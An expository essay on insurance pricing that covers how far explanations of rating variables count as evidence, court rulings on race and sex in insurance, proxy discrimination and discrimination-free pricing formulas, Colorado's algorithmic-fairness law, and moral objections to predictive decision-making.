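The actuary learns more when she fails to find a story. Only one of the four variables without a story is real, so the chance that such a variable is real falls from 50 to 25 percent. This supports the NAIC's advice to look harder at variables that nobody can explain, but gives much less support to relaxing scrutiny of those that somebody can. An outright ban on unexplained variables would also make the actuary give up one of her ten real predictors. A similar rule would have kept doctors from using aspirin for decades because nobody could explain how it worked.

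The figures of 90 and 70 percent are invented, and the result depends on the 70 percent. If people could find stories for only 20 percent of spurious links, a story would raise the chance that a link is real to about 82 percent. The value of an explanation as evidence therefore depends on how easily the same person could have explained a coincidence, and how convincing the explanation sounds is a poor guide to that.

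People seem to be able to explain coincidences very easily. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld gave a well-known demonstration of this in 1949, in a review of wartime research on American soldiers. He listed several findings with obvious reasons for them, such as that men from rural areas were in better spirits in the army than men from cities because country people are used to hardship. He then revealed that the researchers had found the opposite in every case. Readers who had accepted his reasons could presumably have explained the true findings just as easily.

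Explaining a false finding can also make it harder to give up. In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people case histories of two firefighters. Some participants read cases suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters, and others read cases suggesting the opposite. The experimenters later told some participants that the cases were invented. Many of them still believed in the relationship, and the results suggested that working out an explanation had helped the belief persist.

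Neither example involved insurers, and actuaries have training and data that Lazarsfeld's readers lacked. But an actuary who explains a correlation to a regulator in writing is in a similar position, because she already knows which way it runs. She also works for a company that wants to use it. The Casualty Practice Council's concern about bias was therefore reasonable, although the Council cited no experiments.

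### What a stricter version would need

Regulators could make explanations more informative by asking for them before companies see the results. Suppose a car insurer finds that dog owners make more claims, and explains that dogs distract drivers. If dog owners had made fewer claims, the insurer could have said that people who look after animals are responsible. A language model could write either explanation in seconds. Because the insurer could have explained either result after seeing it, its explanation is no evidence for the one it found.

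The NAIC partly recognized this. It asked why an increase in a predictor should raise or lower losses, and wanted results to match the expected direction. But it did not require the insurer to write down the expectation before looking at the data, and an expectation formed afterward will nearly always match. If the actuary with 20 variables had written down her expectations in advance, about half of the seven worthless variables she could explain would have failed to match, since each was equally likely to point either way. If eight of the nine real ones had matched, the chance that a surviving variable was real would have been 8 / 11.5, or about 70 percent instead of 56.

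The actuary would have to specify which comparison her prediction refers to, because a variable's direction can depend on what else is in the model. The NAIC gives the example of a group whose losses look 30 percent below the base level in a simple comparison but 25 percent above it once the model accounts for other variables. Without specifying the comparison, she could call either result "expected".

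New data would protect against coincidence much better than any story. If she retested all 20 variables on fresh claims, an average of only about 0.5 worthless variables would survive, as before. Even if two of the real ones failed because their effects were weak, the chance that a surviving variable was real would be 8 / 8.5, or about 94 percent.

Regulators also need to know how many variables the insurer tried. The NAIC describes a company that tests 1,000 similar variables and picks the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong, so about one in 1,000 worthless variables should reach 0.001. The same p-value would be stronger evidence if the company had tested only one variable. The NAIC therefore suggested that reviewers obtain a list of the variables the insurer considered and rejected, but made it a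 level 4 item. A reviewer could approve a variable based on a persuasive explanation at level 3 without learning how many others the insurer had tested.

Explanations are still useful when an insurer retests its predictions, because only an insurer that knew why the loyalty card predicted claims could foresee that the card would stop predicting them. A false explanation would be worse than none here, because an insurer that believed cardholders were simply careless would expect them to stay careless and would feel safe keeping its prices.

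To find out which explanation is right, the insurer has to work out what each one predicts, as the Federal Trade Commission did for car maintenance. If cardholders are careless, high-mileage drivers with a card should claim more often than high-mileage drivers without one. If the card only indicates mileage, the two groups should claim equally often. The insurer could test this by paying for odometer readings from a sample of its drivers, though the sample would have to be large because most drivers make no claim in a given year.

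A regulator could not reasonably demand such a study for every variable in every model, because the studies would be slow and expensive, and well-established variables such as driving record hardly need them. Requiring one would make more sense for variables that are unfamiliar, have a large effect on prices or came out of a wide search. The NAIC already tells reviewers to look out for unfamiliar predictors, but familiarity is an unreliable guide because people rarely ask for evidence for explanations they have always believed.

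A tested explanation can also give reasons against using the variable it explains. If crime figures predict wind damage because of old roofs, the insurer could record the age of roofs instead. And if the roofs are old because their owners cannot afford to replace them, the insurer has a rational explanation that meets every part of the NAIC's definition, but the regulator still has to decide whether it is a fair reason to charge those owners more.

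## Protected traits and the variables that stand in for them

The law may forbid an insurer to use a variable even when years of data show that it predicts losses and a tested explanation shows why. A *protected trait* is a characteristic, such as race or sex, whose use in decisions the law restricts. Lawmakers can protect a trait while accepting that it is predictive. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), the law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz list four aims lawmakers may have in doing so: to share risks across society, to avoid deterring people from useful acts such as taking a genetic test, to limit or reverse the effects of past discrimination, and to prevent stereotyping.

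### Race-based life insurance

In 1881 the Prudential, which sold small life policies to American workers for a few cents a week, announced that it would pay a third less on the deaths of Black adults than on those of white adults who had paid the same premiums. Black Americans did have higher death rates, but Massachusetts banned the practice in 1884, and several other northern states followed. Some insurers then told their agents to stop seeking Black customers, the kind of avoidance Finger expects when a law forbids a distinction.

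Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, argued in 1896 that the gap in death rates between Black and white Americans came from inherited racial traits, not from how people lived. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois and other critics blamed conditions such as poverty and bad housing. The critics had the better explanation, and it made race-based life insurance prices look worse, because insurers were charging Black customers for conditions that other people had largely forced on them. But few people today would accept those prices even if Hoffman had been right.

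Most insurers had stopped selling new policies at race-based prices by the late 1960s. Some kept collecting the higher premiums on old burial policies for decades, and in 2000 the insurer American General agreed to pay $206 million to settle complaints about them.

### Sex in four court rulings

In the 1970s it was normal to charge men and women different prices, though hardly anyone would still defend charging different prices by race. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required women to make pension contributions 14.84 percent higher than men's, because women live longer on average and so their pensions cost more. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of sex.

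The Court accepted the department's claim that women live longer than men on average. But many of the women would die sooner than the average man and get nothing in return for years of smaller paychecks. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "even a true generalization about the class" was not enough reason to disadvantage someone it did not fit.

Chief Justice Warren Burger objected that nobody can know in advance which women those are. An employer can find out whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy work but not when she will die, so Burger thought employers should be free to use reliable statistics. This is a good objection to Stevens's argument about individuals, which would rule out nearly all insurance. Of the 500 high-risk drivers in the earlier example, about 450 make no claim in a typical year, and they too pay premiums based on a generalization that turns out not to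 fit them.

Stevens had a stronger argument in the wording of the statute. Congress had listed sex alongside race and made no exception for employers who could show that one group cost more. He also denied that equal contributions would burden men unusually, because healthy workers already subsidize the medical benefits of sick ones, and unmarried workers subsidize the pensions of married ones.

Five years later, the Court applied the same reasoning to pension benefits. Arizona let its employees save for retirement through companies it had chosen, all of which paid women less per month than men. Education Week (1983) reported that Nathalie Norris, who was saving $199.50 a month, would get $320 a month for life, while a man saving the same amount would get $354. Arizona argued that the two pensions were worth the same because women collect for longer. If we ignore interest, a man who lived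 for 15 years after retiring would receive $63,720, and a woman would have to live for about 16 years and seven months to receive as much.

In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), five of the nine justices rejected this defense. They pointed out that the two pensions are worth the same only if one may use sex to predict how long a person will live, which was the point in dispute. They added that actuaries could also find differences in life expectancy between races. If accurate tables allowed an employer to pay women less, they would also allow it to pay employees of one race less, and nobody thought Congress had meant to allow that. The companies' tables also left out smoking, weight and medical history, so they distinguished people of the same age only by sex.

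Canada's Supreme Court was more willing to accept statistics. Michael Bates, a young unmarried man, complained in 1983 that Zurich Insurance charged him more for car insurance than a young single woman with the same driving record. Ontario's Human Rights Code let car insurers distinguish by age, sex and marital status on "reasonable and bona fide grounds". According to the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Case summaries*, the majority in *Zurich Insurance Co. v. Ontario* (1992) read this as requiring the insurer to follow sound and accepted insurance practice and to have no practical alternative. The majority held that a correlation satisfied only the first requirement, because relying on averages alone would perpetuate stereotypes. But it ruled for Zurich because insurers then lacked the data to classify drivers another way.

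Two judges dissented. Claire L'Heureux-Dubé wanted the insurer to show a causal connection, which makes her one of the few judges to have adopted something like the causal requirement. She noted that insurers had never isolated the effects of age, sex and marital status in their statistics. She also thought they had an alternative, because Zurich already priced drivers over 25 by their accident records and the distance they drove. Beverley McLachlin accepted the majority's test but thought Zurich had failed it. Because the company had never collected the data, it could not show that there was no alternative, and in her view it should not benefit from that omission.

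A 2004 EU directive required insurers to stop charging men and women different premiums, but it let member states keep exceptions where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium kept one for life insurance, and a consumer association and two individuals challenged it. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exceptions, with effect from 21 December 2012.

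The Council of the European Union, which had adopted the directive, suggested that men and women who pose different risks might not be in comparable situations, so charging them differently would not be unequal treatment. The Court replied that comparability depends on the purpose of the law. The directive was meant to introduce equal premiums, so it already treated men and women as comparable, and an exception without an end date worked against that aim. The Court's argument about consistency does not explain why sex should be treated differently from age, which European insurers may still use.

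The American and European rules are nearly opposite. *Manhart* and *Norris* bind employers but left insurers free to sell the public annuities priced by sex. European insurers cannot do that, but the European Commission concluded in its *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) that workplace pension schemes could still pay men and women different benefits if actuarial data justified it. The two sets of rules cannot both follow from a single principle about when it is fair to use statistics on sex, and much of the difference comes from what each legislature happened to write.

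### Variables that carry a forbidden trait

Once a law bans a trait, insurers may turn to variables correlated with it. The Commission let insurers use a factor correlated with sex if it is a true risk factor "in its own right". They may therefore charge more for cars with powerful engines, even though men drive more of them. But they may not set car premiums by the driver's body weight, which would presumably predict claims only as a proxy for sex, because heavier drivers are more often men.

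American lawyers distinguish proxies from *disparate impact*, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms members of a protected group. Under US employment law, such a practice can be illegal even if nobody intended the harm. The Supreme Court held in 1971 that an employer could not require a high-school diploma for better jobs if the requirement kept Black workers out of them, unless it was related to the work.

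Prince and Schwarcz treat proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact in which a practice is useful to the company at least partly *because* it falls more heavily on a protected group. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Members are more likely than other people to have relatives with these cancers. If the insurer added each applicant's genetic risk to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership is a proxy for genes. It is not a proxy for race, because membership would predict claims as well as before if the insurer added race instead. The higher price would still fall mainly on African Americans, but as a side effect. Checking for a proxy in this way, as the Federal Trade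 Commission did for credit scores, requires data on the protected trait.

In the past, proxy discrimination was usually deliberate. In redlining, for example, banks and insurers refused to serve Black districts, using address as a stand-in for race because they did not want to discriminate openly. Prince and Schwarcz argue that machine learning produces proxies without anyone intending it. An actuary building a traditional model starts with ideas about what might cause claims, whereas a learning algorithm searches all its data for anything that correlates with claims. If a forbidden trait predicts claims and the permitted data do not contain the reason, anything that reveals the trait will improve the forecast, and the algorithm will give it weight. Deleting obvious proxies, such as ZIP code, only leads the algorithm to use less obvious ones.

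Their conclusion depends on that condition about the permitted data. If people of one race claim more only because they have lower incomes, and the model already includes income, then neither race nor a proxy for it would improve the predictions. Genes are different because no ordinary fact about a healthy person captures what a genetic test would show. Prince (2020) told an association of state insurance legislators that when the law bars the use of such a trait, proxy discrimination by algorithms is "inevitable".

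One remedy is to list the variables that insurers may use and forbid all others. The Affordable Care Act does this for American health insurance sold to individuals, where prices may vary only by age, tobacco use, location and family size. Such a list prevents an algorithm from using obscure proxies for protected traits. But a permitted variable such as location can also be a proxy, and a short list excludes many harmless predictors.

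### Averaging the trait out of the price

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, propose a remedy that keeps the permitted variables and removes what they reveal about the protected trait. Suppose that members of group A cost an insurer 100 a year each and members of group B cost 200, wherever they live. There are two neighborhoods of equal size. The first is 80 percent group A and the second is 20 percent group A. An insurer that never looks at group, but does look at addresses, will find these average costs:

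- First neighborhood: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120
- Second neighborhood: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 200 = 180

Within each group, members cost the insurer the same in both neighborhoods. The neighborhood is therefore a pure proxy, and the insurer is charging by group without having recorded anyone's group. Members of group B pay 168 on average, compared with 132 for group A.

In symbols, let *x* be the permitted facts, *d* the protected trait, and μ(*x*, *d*) the expected loss given both. The price that ignores the trait is

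μ(*x*) = Σ μ(*x*, *d*) × P(*d* | *x*)

where the sum runs over the groups. The last term is the share of each group among people with those facts, and this is where the guessing about group comes in. The discrimination-free price replaces it with each group's share of the whole population:

h\*(*x*) = Σ μ(*x*, *d*) × P(*d*)

Half of all customers belong to each group, so the price is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150 in both neighborhoods.

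The formula still allows prices to differ between neighborhoods. Suppose the second neighborhood has more dangerous roads, which raise everyone's costs there by 20 percent, to 120 for group A and 240 for group B. An insurer that ignores group would charge 120 in the first neighborhood and 216 in the second, a gap of 96. The discrimination-free prices are 150 and 180. The remaining gap of 30 reflects the roads, and the other 66 came from the different mix of groups in each neighborhood.

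These prices also have a causal meaning if group affects both where people live and what they claim, and no unrecorded factor affects both. In that case, 150 and 180 are what customers would cost on average if someone had assigned them to neighborhoods at random, as the fuel-station chain assigned its loyalty cards.

The effect also appears in real data. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) reports that Lindholm and colleagues examined a portfolio of car policies. Under standard pricing models, young members of one ethnic minority would have paid more than if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on prices.

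### Objections to the discrimination-free price

To stop a model from inferring people's race, the insurer has to know the race of at least some of them. Many insurers do not record it, and many customers would not want to disclose it. But the insurer needs this information only to build the model. A new customer's quote depends on her permitted facts and on the population shares, so nobody has to ask which group she belongs to. Lindholm and colleagues later designed a neural network that can be trained on records in which the trait is missing for some customers, which they describe in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022).

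*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) goes further by using deliberately scrambled answers. Suppose a customer's phone has a one-in-five chance of reversing her answer before sending it. The insurer can't trust any single answer, but if 44 percent of the answers it receives are "group B", it can work out that the true share is 40 percent, because 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44. More elaborate versions of this calculation can recover the average costs the formula needs.

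Neither method makes up for certain gaps in the data. If hardly anyone from group B lives in the first neighborhood, the insurer has no good evidence of what such a person would cost to insure there, and it has to extrapolate.

The second drawback is lower accuracy. In the original example, the average gap between a customer's price and her expected loss is 32 when the insurer ignores group, and 50 when everyone pays 150. An insurer that adopted the new prices alone would also face adverse selection, since a rival could draw away its customers in the first neighborhood by offering 120, and the insurer would lose an average of 30 on each customer in the second. A law that bound every insurer would prevent such an offer.

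The prices may also fail to cover the claims. In the example with dangerous roads, the average cost is 168 but the average discrimination-free price is 165. The insurer can correct this by raising both prices by about 2 percent, or by choosing slightly different weights for the groups, which Lindholm and colleagues allow. Neither correction reintroduces guessing about a customer's group, because the weights are the same for every customer.

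The formula also conflicts with other ideas of fairness. *Demographic parity* requires prices to have the same distribution in every group. The example with the dangerous roads fails this test, because members of group B still pay 174 on average and members of group A pay 156. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) presents a model with no proxy discrimination whose prices fail all three of the most popular criteria for group fairness, including demographic parity. In *What is fair?*, Lindholm and colleagues proved that neither avoiding proxy discrimination nor achieving group fairness guarantees the other. An insurer could achieve demographic parity by lowering group B's prices until the averages matched, but then it would be setting prices by group.

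Other formulas face such conflicts too. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2017 that three reasonable conditions of fairness between groups cannot all hold for forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome, unless the forecasts are perfect or the groups have the same rate of the outcome. So a regulator has to decide which complaint to address. This formula addresses the complaint that a person was charged for belonging to a group, but the complaint that her group pays more needs a different remedy.

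*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a way to combine the adjustments when a law protects several traits, as most do. It also notes that Lindholm and colleagues now measure how much proxy discrimination affects an insurer's prices, and a regulator could use that measure to decide which insurers to investigate.

### Colorado's law and its missing tests

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) tries to turn these ideas into law. It covers insurers' use of outside consumer data, such as credit scores and shopping habits, and of algorithms that rely on such data. Under the law, an insurer discriminates unfairly, even without intending to, if the data or algorithm correlates with a protected trait such as race or sex, its use leads to disproportionately bad outcomes for people with that trait, and those outcomes go beyond what a reasonable correlation with losses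 and costs would support.

The third condition could excuse a lot. In the first neighborhood example, when the insurer ignores group, members of group B pay 36 more than members of group A but cost the insurer 100 more. Read literally, the law would seem to allow those prices, even though neighborhood predicts claims only because it reveals group. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on how the state tests for unfair discrimination.

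In September 2023, the state's Division of Insurance adopted a first regulation on how life insurers should govern their use of such data. Six days later, it published *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* on testing. Under the draft, life insurers would estimate applicants' race and ethnicity, compare approvals and premiums between groups, and test individual variables.

The Division has since extended the first regulation without completing the second. According to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025), car and health insurers came under the governance rules on 15 October 2025 and had to be able to show compliance from 1 July 2026. The rules cover car insurers' data on how people drive. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) reports that insurers must correct any unfair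 discrimination they find through the tests the Division requires.

Those tests did not yet exist in mid-2026, five years after the law passed. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that on 10 June the Division reissued a notice excusing insurers from describing their tests in annual reports until it adopts testing rules for their line of business. Insurers still had to document how they manage the risk of unfair discrimination, even though the state had not told them how to measure it.

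### Whether an explanation should rescue a variable

A rational explanation, as the NAIC defines it, is not enough by itself to justify an insurer's use of a variable that disadvantages one group more than others. An insurer that priced by body weight could explain that lighter drivers are more often women and that women have fewer serious crashes. This explanation is plausible, any layperson can follow it, and it connects weight with real behavior, but it also shows that weight is a proxy for sex.

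Evidence of a cause can be just as unhelpful. Membership of the BRCA group indicates a gene that causes cancer, so it would pass the loosest form of the causal requirement. Where the law protects genetic information, a regulator who relied on that requirement would approve what the law is supposed to prevent. Prince and Schwarcz list requiring a potential causal connection among the strategies that might work against proxies, but this can help only if the connection does not run through the protected trait.

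An explanation is stronger when it identifies a route from the variable to the loss other than through the protected trait, and the data confirm that route. Engine size can meet this condition if powerful cars cost more to insure whether a man or a woman drives them. The insurer should then charge only for the part of the effect that remains when the model includes the protected trait. In the neighborhood example, that part is the 30 for dangerous roads, not the full 96.

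That answers the charge of proxy discrimination, but members of group B still pay more, and the explanation may give them a new grievance. The roads may be dangerous because the city spent its money elsewhere for decades. Insurers did not cause that, and lower premiums would not make the roads safer. But protecting a trait is partly meant to limit the effects of past discrimination. A lawmaker who takes that aim seriously could reasonably make all drivers share the cost, and better evidence about the roads would not settle whether to do so.

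So an insurer should have to explain any variable with large unequal effects, and also show that no other practical variable predicts about as well with less harm to the group, as the second part of the Canadian test requires. Zurich passed that part in 1992 only because nobody had collected the data that might have revealed an alternative. Under McLachlin's version of the test, Zurich would have lost, and its competitors would have had a reason to look for alternatives.

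## Moral objections from the person being judged

Michael Bates, who challenged Zurich's insurance prices in Canada, could rely on a human rights code that named age, sex and marital status. Most people who dislike a prediction about them have no such law to cite, but they can still object to their treatment. They tend to say that they could not control the fact behind the prediction, that it has nothing to do with the decision, or that the decision-maker judged their group rather than them. They can make any of these complaints while accepting that the prediction is accurate.

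### "I could not control that"

As an argument, this complaint runs:

1. It is unfair to make people worse off because of something they could not control.
2. The customer could not control the fact that raised her price.
3. The higher price makes her worse off.
4. So the higher price is unfair.

The first premise comes from *luck egalitarianism*, the view that people should bear the results of their choices but not of their unchosen circumstances. The premise is too strong as it stands. A man with poor eyesight that glasses can't correct did not choose his condition, yet few people would think it unfair for a car insurer to refuse to cover him.

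Nobody controls their age either, but everyone who lives long enough passes through each age. If drivers pay 800 a year for insurance until they are 25 and 400 afterwards, a 20-year-old pays more than a 40-year-old this year but not necessarily over her whole life. Unequal treatment by race or sex does not even out in this way. Unequal treatment by age does not always even out either, since a 60-year-old whom employers reject as too old cannot live on the wages she earned at 30.

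Illness is harder to classify as chosen or unchosen. A man with lung disease may have inherited a weakness, smoked for thirty years, or both, and he may have started smoking at 14. To charge him only for the part he chose, a life insurer would have to question him about his upbringing and his attempts to quit. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected in 1999 that luck egalitarians would require such intrusive and demeaning judgments. She added that their principle would let a society abandon a reckless driver who needs hospital care.

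Poverty can also result from both choice and circumstance, and charging poor people more can make them poorer. A lender that charges a risky borrower more interest makes it harder for her to repay, so the higher rate may help cause the loss it was meant to cover.

Removing unchosen circumstances from predictions entirely would be difficult. Moritz Hardt and Michael Kim found that in many areas, predictive models were hardly more accurate than simple models that used only people's circumstances and nothing they had done.

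The argument also assumes that a price should reflect what people deserve, but most prices do not. A family of six pays more for food than a couple does, and nobody thinks the grocer is penalizing the parents for having children. An insurer can likewise say that a premium is the cost of cover, not a penalty. It can add that somebody has to pay, and that under a flat price a low-risk driver pays part of the costs of other drivers, whose risk she did not choose.

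A luck egalitarian would reply that the low-risk customer didn't earn her low risk either, so she is only giving up some good luck. That is a reason to share the cost of bad luck, but not a reason to put it on people who happen to buy the same insurance, when taxpayers could share it more widely. The complaint about control is therefore stronger as an argument for a law or a public subsidy than as an accusation against one insurer.

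Insurers can defend a premium as just the cost of cover, whatever the customer's character. They lose this defense when they justify a price by calling some customers irresponsible, as many did with credit scores. They then have to show that those customers were at fault.

### "That has nothing to do with this decision"

Suppose an insurer finds that people who buy certain groceries make more claims. A customer might argue:

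1. People should decide how to treat others only on facts that are relevant to the decision.
2. A fact is not relevant merely because it predicts the outcome.
3. Nothing except prediction connects groceries with driving.
4. So the insurer should not use them.

American courts count evidence as relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The second premise is false by that definition, because every genuine predictor is relevant. The customer must mean something else, most likely that groceries do not cause crashes.

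People do not use "relevant" to mean "causal". A driver's past crashes do not usually cause her future ones, yet about three-quarters of the Americans Kiviat surveyed thought it was fair for car insurers to use accident history. Conversely, a father's crimes may well disrupt his son's childhood and so make the son more likely to offend, but most people would consider those crimes irrelevant to the sentence the son deserves.

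A better account is that relevance depends on the decision's purpose. A court sets bail partly to make sure a defendant returns for trial, so whether he has a settled home is relevant. It is much less relevant to how severely the court should punish him if he is guilty. Purpose also explains why 75 percent of Kiviat's respondents thought it fair for car insurers to use speeding tickets, but only 33 percent thought it fair for lenders. For credit reports, the figures were 36 percent for car insurers and 68 percent for lenders. She adds that people expect information to stay in its proper setting. They give their medical history to a doctor and their credit history to a mortgage broker, but most would balk at switching the two.

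Relevance is more than a causal link, but appealing to it cannot settle a dispute between people who disagree about a decision's purpose. Grocery purchases that predict claims are relevant to car insurance if its purpose is to match prices to expected claims, but not if its purpose is to make people pay for how they drive. Objecting that a fact is irrelevant is still useful because it makes the insurer say which purpose it has in mind. The idea of relevance is also easy to abuse, since people may call a fact relevant just because companies have always used it.

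### "You judged my group and not me"

This complaint is probably the most familiar of the three:

1. People have a right to be treated as individuals.
2. Someone who judges a person by the average for a group does not treat her as an individual.
3. The insurer set her price from the average for people who share her recorded facts.
4. So the insurer violated her right.

Like Justice Stevens's argument in *Manhart*, the second premise would rule out nearly all insurance. It would also condemn much ordinary behavior. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, describes a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store and asks someone in uniform for help. The child judges a stranger entirely by apparent group membership and does nothing wrong.

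Yet relying on a group average can seem wrong even when the probabilities are clear. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) imagines a Mrs. Smith who is injured when she swerves to avoid a weaving taxi late at night. She saw that it was a cab but not what color it was. The town has two cab companies, Red Cab and Green Cab, and Red Cab ran six of the ten cabs out that night, so the probability that one of its cabs caused the accident is 0.6. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more probable than not, so Mrs. Smith should win, but most people are uncomfortable with making Red Cab pay. If courts followed this rule in 100 such accidents, Red Cab would pay for all of them, including the 40 or so that Green Cab caused.

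Thomson thought people lacked *individualized evidence*, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in question. A witness who says the cab looked red provides such evidence, because the cab's being red would explain why it looked red to him. News that Red Cab's drivers had been at a drunken party that evening also counts, because the party would explain the accident.

Such evidence doesn't have to make the claim more probable. Suppose that each company ran half the cabs, and that a witness who names the right color six times in ten said "red". The probability would again be 0.6. Thomson was inclined, with some hesitation, to explain the difference by saying that a jury relying only on the share of cabs would be right by luck. She compared such a jury to someone who is sure that a friend with five of the 100 tickets in a lottery will lose. He may be right, but he doesn't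 *know* it, and he shouldn't tell the friend to throw the tickets away. Statistics can also be individualized evidence. If a company's workforce differs greatly in race from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the figures and its rejection of a particular applicant.

An insurer can answer that its position differs from a jury's because it can charge a 19-year-old an accurate average price without declaring that she will crash. The driver can still use Thomson's distinction to ask for a price based on her own record of hard braking, which has a causal connection to her future crashes that a loyalty card lacks.

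The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalization in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that evidence about an individual also relies on generalizations. A court believes an eyewitness because people who see things in similar conditions are usually right. At the time, American airline pilots had to retire at 60, and critics wanted airlines to test each pilot instead. Those tests would also rely on generalizations, since a heart test predicts a collapse in the cockpit only because other people with the same result have collapsed. Schauer thought that a generalization with a sound statistical basis is often a reasonable ground for a rule, even though some people do not fit it, and that general rules help ensure that officials treat people alike. He was more cautious about race, partly because people tend to give it too much weight even where it has some predictive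 value.

This refutes the idea that anyone can judge people without generalizing, but it is no objection to Thomson, who accepted that our confidence in a causal link may itself rest on statistics. It also doesn't settle whether an airline should prefer the age limit or the heart test.

Two philosophers have tried to explain what treating people as individuals requires if it allows generalizing. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed in 2011 that it means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. An insurer that prices by age would fail this test if it ignored the mileage records in its own files, but could pass if it used both. An awkward consequence is that the more an insurer finds out about its customers, the better it treats them as individuals, so it might do best by putting a tracker in every car. The proposal avoids this only if what counts as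 "reasonably" available depends partly on privacy.

*Treating People as Individuals* (Eidelson 2013) bases the requirement on respect for people's autonomy, their capacity to shape their own lives. A decision-maker should give fair weight to the choices a person has already made, and should not treat her future choices as if her group membership determined them. *Differences that make a difference* describes an ambitious young woman whom an employer might reject because women more often leave jobs to raise children, though she has never considered doing so. Lippert-Rasmussen could object that the employer ignored her record. Eidelson could object even if she had no record yet, because the employer treated a decision that was hers to make as already settled. His account applies less readily to facts that do not involve choices, such as living where hail is common.

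Beeghly thinks that both proposals avoid condemning the lost child but that neither explains everything wrong with wrongful stereotyping. Her main example is Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter. In 1965 its managers told staff not to serve troublemakers, and the staff turned away anyone who looked queer. Even if those customers had been rowdier on average, Dewey's could have waited to see who misbehaved. An insurer can't wait, because it must set the price before the year begins. The complaint about being judged by one's group is therefore strongest when the decision-maker ignores better evidence about the person that it already has or could easily get.

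### Premiums, jobs and prison terms

Thomson argued that the confidence we need before acting on a belief depends on what we would lose by acting if it is false, compared with what we would lose by not acting if it is true. The same accuracy may therefore be enough for one decision but not for another.

Both kinds of mistake in a car premium cost money, and the insurer can correct them the following year. Even a high-risk driver will probably not make a claim, but her premium covers her if she does. Her complaints are weaker if another insurer will weigh the facts differently, and stronger if the law requires her to buy cover and every insurer uses the same score.

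An employer must either hire a candidate or reject her, even when it is unsure how well she would do. But it can often learn more about her easily, from an interview or a sample of her work, so she has a stronger complaint than the driver if it relies on her group instead. Eidelson's concern about autonomy also applies, because how well she does depends partly on what she chooses to do once she has the job.

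The objections are strongest in criminal justice. In another of Thomson's cases, Tice and Simonson independently fire shotguns at a man they both hate. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five. A single pellet kills the man, and the probability that it was Tice's is 0.95. When a researcher asked judges to express "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability, more than two-thirds of them chose 0.95 or less. Thomson expected readers to be at least as uncomfortable about convicting Tice of murder as about making Red Cab pay, even though Tice is plainly guilty of attempted murder.

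Forecasts of reoffending are much less certain than that. Suppose that 30 of every 100 prisoners would commit a crime in the year after release. A judge who kept all 100 in prison for an extra year would prevent those crimes, but the other 70 people would spend that year in prison because of crimes they were never going to commit. Unlike a premium, prison is also meant to express blame, so it matters what the person deserves. Young people reoffend more often, yet courts commonly treat youth as a reason for leniency because the young are less responsible for what they do. A parole board could still use a forecast to help decide whom to release early, within a sentence that the crime has already justified, but a prisoner it turns down could fairly ask what evidence it has about him.

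### *Against Predictive Optimization*

The three complaints concern facts about a person, whereas Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to a whole way of making decisions. An organization uses machine learning to predict what a person will do or what will happen to them, then acts on the prediction. They imagine a state that abolishes its minimum driving age and licenses anyone whose predicted risk is low enough. Neighborhood and wealth predict accidents there, so families move to richer districts to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who are refused a license cannot find out why. Wang and colleagues think most real uses of such predictions are no better than this one, and that we have merely grown used to them.

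They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely. One was COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether defendants will offend again, and another was Velogica, which helps life insurers accept and price applicants. They found seven recurring flaws:

- A good prediction may lead to a bad decision. Setting high bail for a defendant because he seems likely to reoffend can make him more likely to do so.
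- The data may not record what matters. Courts care about crime, but the records show arrests.
- The model may come from a different population. In some places that used one pretrial tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detained too many people.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict. A formula with two facts about each defendant did about as well as COMPAS, which had 137.
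- Errors fall unequally on different groups, and no technical adjustment can satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness.
- A proper system of appeals is expensive, which reduces the savings from automation.
- People adapt to the rule. A proposal to give kidneys to the patients who would live longest with them would have weakened patients' incentive to look after the kidneys they had.

Developers usually promote these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Because the flaws undermine all three claims, Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system is illegitimate by default, and that its developer should have to show how it avoids these flaws. They accept that an advertisement should require less justification than detention. More should be required where the person has little choice, where the consequences are severe, and where the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity.

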